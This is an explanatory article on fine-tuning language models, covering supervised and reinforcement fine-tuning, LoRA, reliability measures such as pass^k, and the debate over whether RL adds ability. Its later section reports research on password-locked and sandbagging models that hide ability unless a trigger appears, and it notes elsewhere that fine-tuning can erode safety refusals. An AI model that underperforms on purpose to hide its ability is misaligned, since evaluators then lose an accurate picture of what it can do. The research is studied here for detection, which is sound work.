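# Fine-tuning language models: gains in reliability and limits on access for safety

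## What do fine-tuning, base model and reliability mean?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or graded answers. A business might fine-tune a general-purpose model to sort support tickets into its own categories, or to extract dates from contracts and return them in a fixed format. The original model can often do such a job some of the time, and fine-tuning makes it do the job more consistently. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also depends on these weights, so fine-tuning can weaken that tendency, either accidentally or deliberately. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and limit how customers can fine-tune the model. Others publish the weights, after which anyone with suitable hardware can train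 the model further.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different tokens at any point, and each then continues from different text. Small risks add up in a long answer. If each of 200 tokens had a 0.1% chance of introducing an error that ruins the answer, about 18% of answers would be ruined.

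A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Near zero, the software picks the top token almost every time. At higher values the answers vary more, which is sometimes useful. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They found that a small version did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt at a problem, and at 0.8 when it had a hundred attempts and at least one had to be correct.

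Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model fully repeatable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, but identical runs still ended differently. They attributed the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and changing load on the provider's servers.

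### The stages of training and the two base models

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The training program adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of documents. At this point the model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction training then teaches it to respond as an assistant, using examples of requests with good answers and ratings of the model's own answers. Safety training makes the model likely to refuse dangerous requests. Instruction and safety training overlap a good deal in practice, and developers now also add training on hard problems with checkable answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, attributes significant recent gains to techniques that let systems use more computation on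 intermediate steps before answering.

The term "base model" can refer to either end of this sequence. Researchers mostly use it for the pretrained model, which has had no instruction or safety training. Companies that sell fine-tuning use it for whatever model a particular job starts from. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, tells them to choose a base model for each job. This can be one of OpenAI's finished models or a model the customer has already fine-tuned.

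The Codex paper shows how much the difference can matter. Chen and colleagues trained pretrained GPT models on 159 gigabytes of public Python code to make Codex, then trained Codex on correctly working standalone functions to make Codex-S. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic checks. With one attempt per problem, the pretrained GPT model solved none, Codex solved 28.8% and Codex-S solved 37.7%. Somebody could truthfully report Codex-S's gain over "the base model" as either 37.7 points, measured from the pretrained GPT model, or 8.9 points, measured from Codex.

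Comparisons with a pretrained model tend to overstate the benefit of fine-tuning for another reason. A pretrained model may fail a test because it does not respond to instructions, and a little training of almost any kind can fix that. A customer who starts from a finished assistant does not get this easy gain. Codex is also an extreme case of fine-tuning, since it was trained for 100 billion tokens and customers' jobs are often tiny by comparison. Chen and colleagues found that with so much code, starting from pretrained weights sped up training but did not improve the final result.

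### Methods of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on pairs of prompts and desired answers. For each pair, the training program computes the probability that the model gives to the desired answer, token by token, and nudges the weights so that this probability rises. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{Z}} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

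where Φ stands for the weights, x is a prompt, y is the desired answer, and y_t is the answer's t-th token. The sums run over every token of every answer in the training set Z. OpenAI accepts jobs with as few as 10 examples and reports improvements from 50 to 100. It recommends starting with 50 well-made examples, and rethinking the task if those have no effect. It also tells customers to hold some data back for testing, because a model can memorise its examples and do no better on new cases, a failure known as overfitting.

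Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) replaces the fixed answer with a score. For each prompt, the system samples several answers from the model, scores them with a grader, and changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A grader can be a simple comparison with a reference answer or another language model applying a marking scheme. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a company that answers customers' security questionnaires. Half of the score comes from an exact match on a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and half from a second model's rating of the explanation. OpenAI warns that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve this way, since there are no good answers to reinforce. A model that already gets the top score every time has nothing to gain either. If a lucky guess can earn full marks, training also rewards bad reasoning that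 happens to reach the right answer.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, concerns which numbers the training changes. It works with different training goals. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves the owner with a second model as large as the first. LoRA keeps each original matrix of weights W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows and r = 4, the original holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until the first training step. Hu and colleagues applied this to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 and cut the file for a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred such versions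 plus one shared copy of GPT-3 take about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. On their tests, quality matched or beat that of full fine-tuning. *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes the method in these terms, with small matrices added to every linear layer and merged into the original weights before use, so the model runs no slower. Cheaper training helps a provider serve many customers, and it also lowers the cost for anyone retraining a downloaded model.

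### Who holds the weights, and where the safeguards are

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data, the provider trains the model on its own servers, and the customer gets a name for calling the new version. The weights never leave the provider, which can screen the data, test the result and withdraw the model later. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these powers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines such models as ones whose parameters anyone can freely download and adapt, and stresses that a developer cannot recall them after release. Some developers do both. OpenAI, for example, has sold hosted fine-tuning for some models and published the weights of others, the gpt-oss family. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, lists GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family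 among models with fully released weights. It found no tamper-resistant safeguards (ones built to survive further training) on either.

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards, such as refusals, are built into the model's weights. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests before they reach it and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. Developers increasingly combine safeguards, a strategy that the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence-in-depth. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so fine-tuning a hosted model may erode its refusals while the provider's filters keep running. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters, so that only the safeguards in the weights remain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls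 the safeguards on released models "relatively easy to remove" and says that filtering the training data is currently the hardest to undo. Such filtering keeps dangerous material out of the model's training, so later training has less to bring back.

Access gating means limiting who may fine-tune, which models they may tune, what data they may use, or when they may start. OpenAI's RFT service has had nearly all of these limits. According to *openai now has an rl api which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an organisation had to verify itself before using the service by having someone upload pictures of their ID and face. The service covered only one model, o4-mini, and training files had to pass an automated screen. OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users.

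### Reliability and ability

A model has the ability to do a task if it can do it at all, and it is reliable if it does it every time, including when a user words the request differently or a tool returns an error. Rabanser and colleagues borrow a fuller definition from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into consistency across identical runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (limits on how bad a failure can get). Fine-tuning for a narrow job is mostly meant to improve consistency and robustness.

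Two similar-looking measures separate ability from consistency. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (said "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If p is the model's success rate on a given task and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[p^k\right]$$

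where E means the average over tasks. pass@k suits a programmer who can run tests on ten candidate programs and keep one that works. For an agent that handles refunds, where each customer gets one attempt, pass^k is the better guide.

Suppose model A succeeds on every task 80% of the time, while model B always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest. Both score 80% on an ordinary benchmark. For A, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%. B gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, so both measures stay at 80%.

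| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| pass^5 divided by pass@1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

The ratio in the fourth row comes from *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, which uses it with three attempts to separate robustness from average success. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the model's probability of success on a task. It is 0 when the model succeeds half the time on every task, and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails on each one. Because a model that fails every task also scores 1, the figure means little without the success rate.

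A and B need different remedies. A can already do every task, and fine-tuning can make its good answers come up more often. B lacks the ability to do some tasks. RFT on those tasks would have no successes to work with, although SFT could still supply correct answers from outside. B does have one practical advantage. As Rabanser and colleagues point out in general terms, when failures fall on a fixed set of tasks, an operator can find those tasks and send them to a person.

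To estimate the two measures, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate of pass@k that Chen and colleagues use, and the one for pass^k from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, are

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

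Each fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs, chosen from the n, that contain only failures or only successes. With 8 runs and 4 successes, pass^2 is 6/28, or 21%. Squaring the observed success rate of one half would give 25%, and this method overestimates on average when n is small. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses that simpler formula, (c/n)^k, in an example where an agent with a 70% success rate completes three flight rebookings in a row 34.3% of the time. The estimates also require independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against treating the test cases of one submitted program as separate attempts.

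A larger mistake is to raise a benchmark's average score to the power k, which treats every model as if it were model A. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so passes three in a row about 42% of the time. It adds that by ten attempts pass@k nears 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. That holds for a single task with a middling success rate, but model B's pass@k and pass^k would stay equal however many attempts it made.

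Real models fall in between. τ-bench, which introduced pass^k, has an agent deal with a simulated customer, then compares the shop's or airline's database with the correct final state. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in one attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had had the same 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had behaved like model B. Evidently it handled some tasks dependably and was erratic on others.

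### Wording and format

Repeated runs of one prompt don't show how a model's performance varies when users type the same request differently. The best-known early measurement of this is by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They took 53 classification tasks, kept the instructions and worked examples fixed, and changed only the formatting (the punctuation after a field's name, capital letters and spacing). For each task they recorded the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest they report, on the open-weight model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction training did not eliminate the spread, and no format suited all models. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2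 models beat the other by at least two points, changing the format reversed the result about 14% of the time.

Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect today, but the problem has persisted in later models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews later work, including an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which rewording a prompt changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. It concludes that instruction training raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity to wording in place, though much of the evidence it cites dates from 2024.

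The form of the answer matters as well. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares matched versions of the same question (multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended) and examines whether training on several of these formats reduces disagreement between a model's answers. For a business, the issue is often layout, since a correct answer in the wrong layout is a failure if a program has to read it. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists consistent formatting among the benefits of fine-tuning.

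The best evidence on more recent models comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, the latest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They gave the models 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, ran each task five times, and tried five rewordings of every instruction. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Most agents coped well with injected tool errors, but some lost accuracy when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task.

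Recent models broke fewer rules and estimated their own success rate better. The airline tasks also offer a check on whether flawed tests explain the inconsistency. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, and dropping those raised accuracy for every model but did not reliably improve consistency. These results come from only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up on each, and the sample ends in mid-2026.

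A model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, so one might object that unreliability is just incomplete ability. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, but reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Succeeding every time also gets harder with heavy use. A model that succeeds 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred attempts without a failure.

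## Why does fine-tuning make a model more consistent?

A prompt usually leaves part of the task unspecified. Suppose a business uses a model to label support tickets as billing, technical or account issues. The model might return only the label, add a sentence of commentary, or return something else, such as a question about the ticket. Its training text contains examples of all of these, so each has some probability, and random sampling can produce a different one on each run. Software that accepts only the label will fail on some runs, even when the answer names the right category.

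A longer prompt can narrow the possible readings, but the model still has to infer the intended one each time. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that one reading becomes the default. Lowering the temperature doesn't have the same effect. Suppose the most likely answer to "Classify this ticket" is a bare label, while the most likely answer to "What kind of ticket is this?" is a label with commentary. At a temperature of zero, the model will nearly always answer the first prompt with a bare label and the second with a label and commentary. Fine-tuning on bare labels can make a bare label the most likely answer to both.

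### How supervised fine-tuning shifts probability

A language model computes a score z for each possible output, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a single example, the SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired output y. Its gradient on the scores is the probability minus the target:

$$L = -\log p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - t_i$$

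Here t is 1 for the desired output and 0 for all others. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so the desired output's score rises in proportion to 1 − p, and every other output's score falls in proportion to its own probability.

Real models score tokens, but the ticket example is easier to follow if each kind of answer counts as one output. Let the bare label have a probability of 0.55, the label with commentary 0.30 and anything else 0.15. One gradient step of size 1 towards the bare label raises its score by 0.45 and lowers the other two by 0.30 and 0.15. Its new probability is

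$$\frac{0.55\,e^{0.45}}{0.55\,e^{0.45}+0.30\,e^{-0.30}+0.15\,e^{-0.15}} = \frac{0.863}{1.214} \approx 0.71$$

A second step raises the probability of a bare label to about 0.79, and a third raises it to about 0.84. Over the three steps, the chance of getting a bare label five times in a row (pass^5) rises from 5% to 42%. Each step is smaller than the one before because the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1.

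In practice the training program changes the weights, which in turn determine the scores:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i (p_i - t_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta}$$

where θ stands for the weights. Every prompt uses the same weights, so a change made for one ticket also moves the scores for similar tickets. That is how fifty examples can affect thousands of tickets that never appeared in the training data. It also means that training on one task can disturb another.

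The examples also need to agree with one another. If 70% of a team's examples for similar tickets contain bare labels and 30% contain commentary, the average gradient reaches zero when the model gives those outputs probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the team has trained the model to be inconsistent in the same proportions. OpenAI describes the result of SFT as a model that "more reliably produces your desired style and content", which assumes that the examples have one style. For RFT, OpenAI tells customers to check that qualified experts, working independently from the same instructions, reach the same answers. If they don't, the task may be too ambiguous and need rewriting.

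SFT updates a model most strongly when the desired output has a probability p near zero, because the update scales with 1 − p. It can therefore teach the model an answer it would almost never have produced by itself, but it risks overfitting.

### How reinforcement fine-tuning shifts probability

RFT repeats its cycle of sampling, grading and updating many times, and each round samples from the model updated in the previous round. It uses no outside answers, so the model learns only from grades on its own attempts.

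If each complete answer again counts as one output, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where r is an answer's reward and r̄ is the model's average reward on that prompt. Answers that beat the average gain probability and the rest lose it. The factor p is there because the system can only reinforce answers that it samples. Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. The push towards the successful answer is then p(1 − p), which is largest at a success rate of one half and falls to zero at both 0% and 100%. This accounts for OpenAI's guidance that RFT cannot help a model with a 0% success rate or one that already gets full marks. At a success rate of 1%, the push is a hundred times weaker than the SFT push towards the same answer.

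In practice, a system has to estimate the average reward from a handful of attempts. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With one success in eight attempts, the successful answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of training. This happens often on hard problems. All eight attempts fail 92% of the time when the success rate is 1%, but only 6% of the time when it is 30%.

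*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of the starting success rate. The study used RFT to train several small open-weight models to produce one film quotation, with a reward only for the exact words. RFT raised Qwen2-7B's success rate from 3.5% to 99.9%, but raised Qwen3-1.7B's from 0.5% to only 10%. Qwen3-8B did not produce the quotation once in 10,000 samples before training, and RFT left its rate at zero. After SFT raised that model's rate to 43%, RFT took it to 100%.

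Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, to keep the text fluent and to limit exploitation of flaws in the grader. Clay and colleagues give the standard objective, which in slightly different notation is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the starting model's distribution over answers, π is the new one, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. A larger β makes the penalty weigh more. The best possible solution is

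$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as log Z minus the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when π equals π*.

Take a model that succeeds 30% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and β at 0.5. Its new success rate is

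$$\frac{0.30\,e^{2}}{0.30\,e^{2}+0.70} = \frac{2.217}{2.917} \approx 0.76$$

The chance of five successes in a row rises from about 0.2% to 25%. The formula multiplies any odds of success by e², or about 7.4, so a success rate of 1% rises to about 7%, while a rate of 0 stays at 0.

The formula describes an ideal case, and real training often departs from its prediction. In the ideal case, all correct answers have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and keep their relative proportions. The success rate then rises on every problem where it was above zero and below 100%, and pass@k cannot fall for any k. When an actual run lowers pass@k, the cause must be in how the run works in practice, such as its small samples or the weights that all problems share.

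Training can make a model more uniform even when the rewards carry no information. Clay and colleagues gave random rewards to two models on about 100 maths prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maths scores rose. The researchers attribute this to the rewards falling mostly on the answers the model already gave most often, which in its case tended to be correct. OLMo 3 also became slightly more certain of its outputs, but its accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 86% to about 32%. With random rewards on a broad mix of prompts, OLMo 3 became less certain and lost ability in every area tested.

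### Does reinforcement learning add ability or concentrate it?

In the idealised formula, RFT can only reweight answers that the starting model might already give. Researchers disagree about how well this describes real training, and the dispute matters to anyone who hopes RFT will get a model to do something it has never done.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, proposed a test. If training adds ability, the tuned model should solve problems that the starting model fails even with hundreds of attempts. They compared models before and after RFT on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The tuned models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. One run trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-level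 maths problems, with these results on 821 problems held back for testing:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The tuned models solved almost no individual problems that their starting models had not also solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one tuned model solved 19, all of which were among the 23 that its starting model solved. In one series of programming problems, a tuned model solved 20, including only one that was not among the 23 its starting model solved. Because a wrong argument can end in the right number, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the starting models' correct answers to the hardest mathematics problems. In most cases, at least one answer had a valid argument. Programs are even less likely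 to be right by luck, because they must pass a set of tests. The researchers also found that the starting model gave a high probability to the tuned model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems.

The researchers concluded that RFT makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently, and that the starting model limits what it can solve. Distillation, in which a developer uses SFT to train a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every number of attempts. This is what the gradients would suggest, since SFT gets its targets from outside the model.

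In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Training length alone cannot explain the disagreement, because pass@256 kept falling as Yue and colleagues' run went on. By 450 steps, however, that run had gone through the same 2,000 problems almost 29 times. Cai and colleagues describe the runs that expand ability as both long and carefully controlled.

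Repeated training on the same problems is central to the explanation in Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts per problem. A problem solved even once in eight attempts is already almost certain to be solved within 256, so further training on it can't improve pass@256, but can still concentrate the model on a few solutions. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two hard test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

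Chen, Zheng and colleagues also tracked the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so pass@256 fell. This suggests that a model can learn to solve new problems even when its pass@256 falls. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's. They penalised failures, so the model still learned from a group of eight failures. Making the wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for all other answers, including any correct ones.

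These results are consistent with the rule that a success probability of zero stays at zero, because a model can have no successes in a sample and still have a small chance of success. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, for example, has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The starting model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the "newly solvable" problems, and the researchers ran a separate check on sampling noise to address this possibility. The experiments were also limited to a single training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

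A more informative reward can make up for a shortage of successes. Clay and colleagues took one AIME problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of attempts. With a reward only for the correct final answer, RFT raised this to 10.2%. They then used a grader that gave partial credit for each of five steps in a valid solution, and the success rate reached 92.2%. Some of the resulting solutions combined steps in ways that differed from the reference solution. Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that RFT can teach behaviour with negligible probability in the starting model, but 3.9% is not negligible. When they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, lowering its success rate to 0%, RFT with partial credit taught it some of the intermediate steps, but the success rate stayed at 0%. They also trained and tested on the same problem, using a grader built from a known solution,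 and few real tasks have such a grader.

Cai and colleagues gave models examples of success that they lacked. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, used SFT on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then ran RFT on a wider set. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RFT lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the worked solutions came from a teacher, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation as well as it fits the case for reinforcement learning. In practice, a few examples can give RFT successes to reinforce.

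*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model can learn any problem on which it sometimes earns a reward. It also reviews studies in which models learned separate skills through SFT and then learned to combine them through RFT. Some of the dispute over new abilities is about whether a new combination of old skills counts as one, which is partly a matter of definition.

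### What changes when RFT concentrates a model's answers

"Concentrating" could simply mean exaggerating a model's existing preferences. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B and 120 AIME problems on which RFT had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They sampled from the starting model in a way that strongly favours the complete answers to which it assigns the highest probability. On the AIME problems, this did no better than picking the most probable token at every step. On an easier set of problems, across three models, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RFT.

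The formula for the RFT optimum suggests why. It multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so rare and common correct answers get the same factor. Exaggerating the model's existing preferences favours common answers, right or wrong, so it helps mainly when the most common answer is correct, which is more likely on easier problems.

Zhang and colleagues let the starting model write each answer but used the tuned model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from fine-tuning. Forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright", the tuned model's usual first word, alone recovered 35%. The tuned model also wrote "Wait" more often, typically before checking its work, but inserting that word by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The benefit depended on choosing the right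 token at the right place, and each choice affected all the text that followed.

In the experiment, RFT also made the form of the answers much more consistent, but their conclusions only slightly more so. Among 16 answers to the same problem, the average number of different openings fell from 15.6 before tuning to 3.2 after, while the number of different final answers fell from 9.4 to 8.0.

Some of the measured gain from RFT may come from how the model formats its answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that a more lenient rule for locating the final answer in a response raised the starting model's score on every test. They interpret part of the gain from short RFT runs as the model learning to put its answer where the grader can find it. This makes the model more reliable for a business whose software reads the output, but it should not count as better reasoning.

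With 256 attempts, Zhang and colleagues' tuned model solved 61.4% of problems, about the same as the starting model's 61.6%. A mixture of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the tuned model, though its lead over the starting model could be due to chance. The tuned model's choices were therefore useful even on problems it rarely solved by itself. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove RFT created new lines of reasoning, because the mixture is a third system and a limited number of attempts can't show everything a model might produce.

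*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training a 14-billion-parameter model, calls its own evidence for concentration decisive. RFT raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the starting model solved more problems when both had 64 attempts. The test had only 30 problems, however, so a single problem changes pass@64 by more than three points. The larger experiments support the more limited conclusion that ordinary RFT with all-or-nothing rewards mostly makes a model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. It can also make some new problems solvable while the model loses the ability to solve others. Nearly all of this work concerns mathematics and models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the much larger training runs at leading companies.

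### Bringing out ability that a model does not show

When a model has an ability that ordinary prompts fail to reveal, a small amount of fine-tuning may greatly improve its performance without teaching it much. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), SFT on 1,000 examples brought a model's reasoning up to the level of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The paper's explanation is that the model could already reason after pretraining and learned from the examples to lay out its reasoning step by step. The paper also claims that pretraining sets the true upper limit on performance, which is hard to reconcile with the distillation results.

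With natural examples like this, nobody knows for certain what the model could do before fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created cases where this was known. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. They wanted to learn whether developers who test a model for dangerous abilities can rely on fine-tuning to reveal them.

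On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving maths problems, SFT on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a long answer carries more information and is harder to memorise. SFT trains the model to predict every token of a program, but a multiple-choice answer gives it little more than one letter to predict. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, so the training evidently switched the model back to its stronger behaviour rather than teaching it mathematics piece by piece. Demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less performance, regardless of how many were used.

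RFT also worked without any demonstrations, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It did poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it almost never reached a correct answer. The same shortage of successes stalled the film-quotation experiment.

These models were deliberately artificial and had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers had strengthened the hidden skill just before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover it as models that learned to hide it later.

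Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, repeated the test on a 70-billion-parameter model. One team built the models, and another tried to identify which were hiding ability. A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model that was hiding it. But the same training sometimes improved models that were hiding nothing, so improvement after fine-tuning did not prove concealment. The researchers also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to.

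An evaluator who sees a jump in performance therefore still has to work out how much of it comes from existing abilities and how much from new ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for separating the two. The distinction matters less for many business uses. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that when a model can already produce the desired behaviour reliably, and the examples or rewards cover it well, SFT and RFT both mainly stabilise it. Much of the training for format, style and following instructions can be of this kind, and the choice between SFT and RFT then depends on how much data each needs and how stable the training is.

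## How large are the gains, and when does prompting do as well?

Much of the early evidence that fine-tuning improves reliability came from customers' own measurements. In December 2021 OpenAI let every user of its API fine-tune GPT-3, and *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) reported results from some early users. One raised its share of correct outputs from 83% to 95%. Keeper Tax, which searches bank transactions for tax write-offs, went from 85% to 93% accuracy by adding about 500 training examples a week. Viable, which turns customer feedback into written reports, improved the accuracy of its summaries from 66% to 90%. OpenAI also mentioned a customer whose unreliable outputs fell from 17% to 5%. This may be the same customer as the first, since 83% and 95% correct would leave 17% and 5% incorrect.

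Such gains are worth more in a job with several steps. If a job has ten steps, one error ruins it, and errors occur independently, the chance of finishing without an error is the success rate to the tenth power:

| Case | Correct before | Correct after | Ten in a row, before | Ten in a row, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed customer | 83% | 95% | 16% | 60% |
| Keeper Tax | 85% | 93% | 20% | 48% |
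| Viable | 66% | 90% | 2% | 35% |

Real errors often cluster on difficult inputs, so more jobs finish cleanly than the table suggests.

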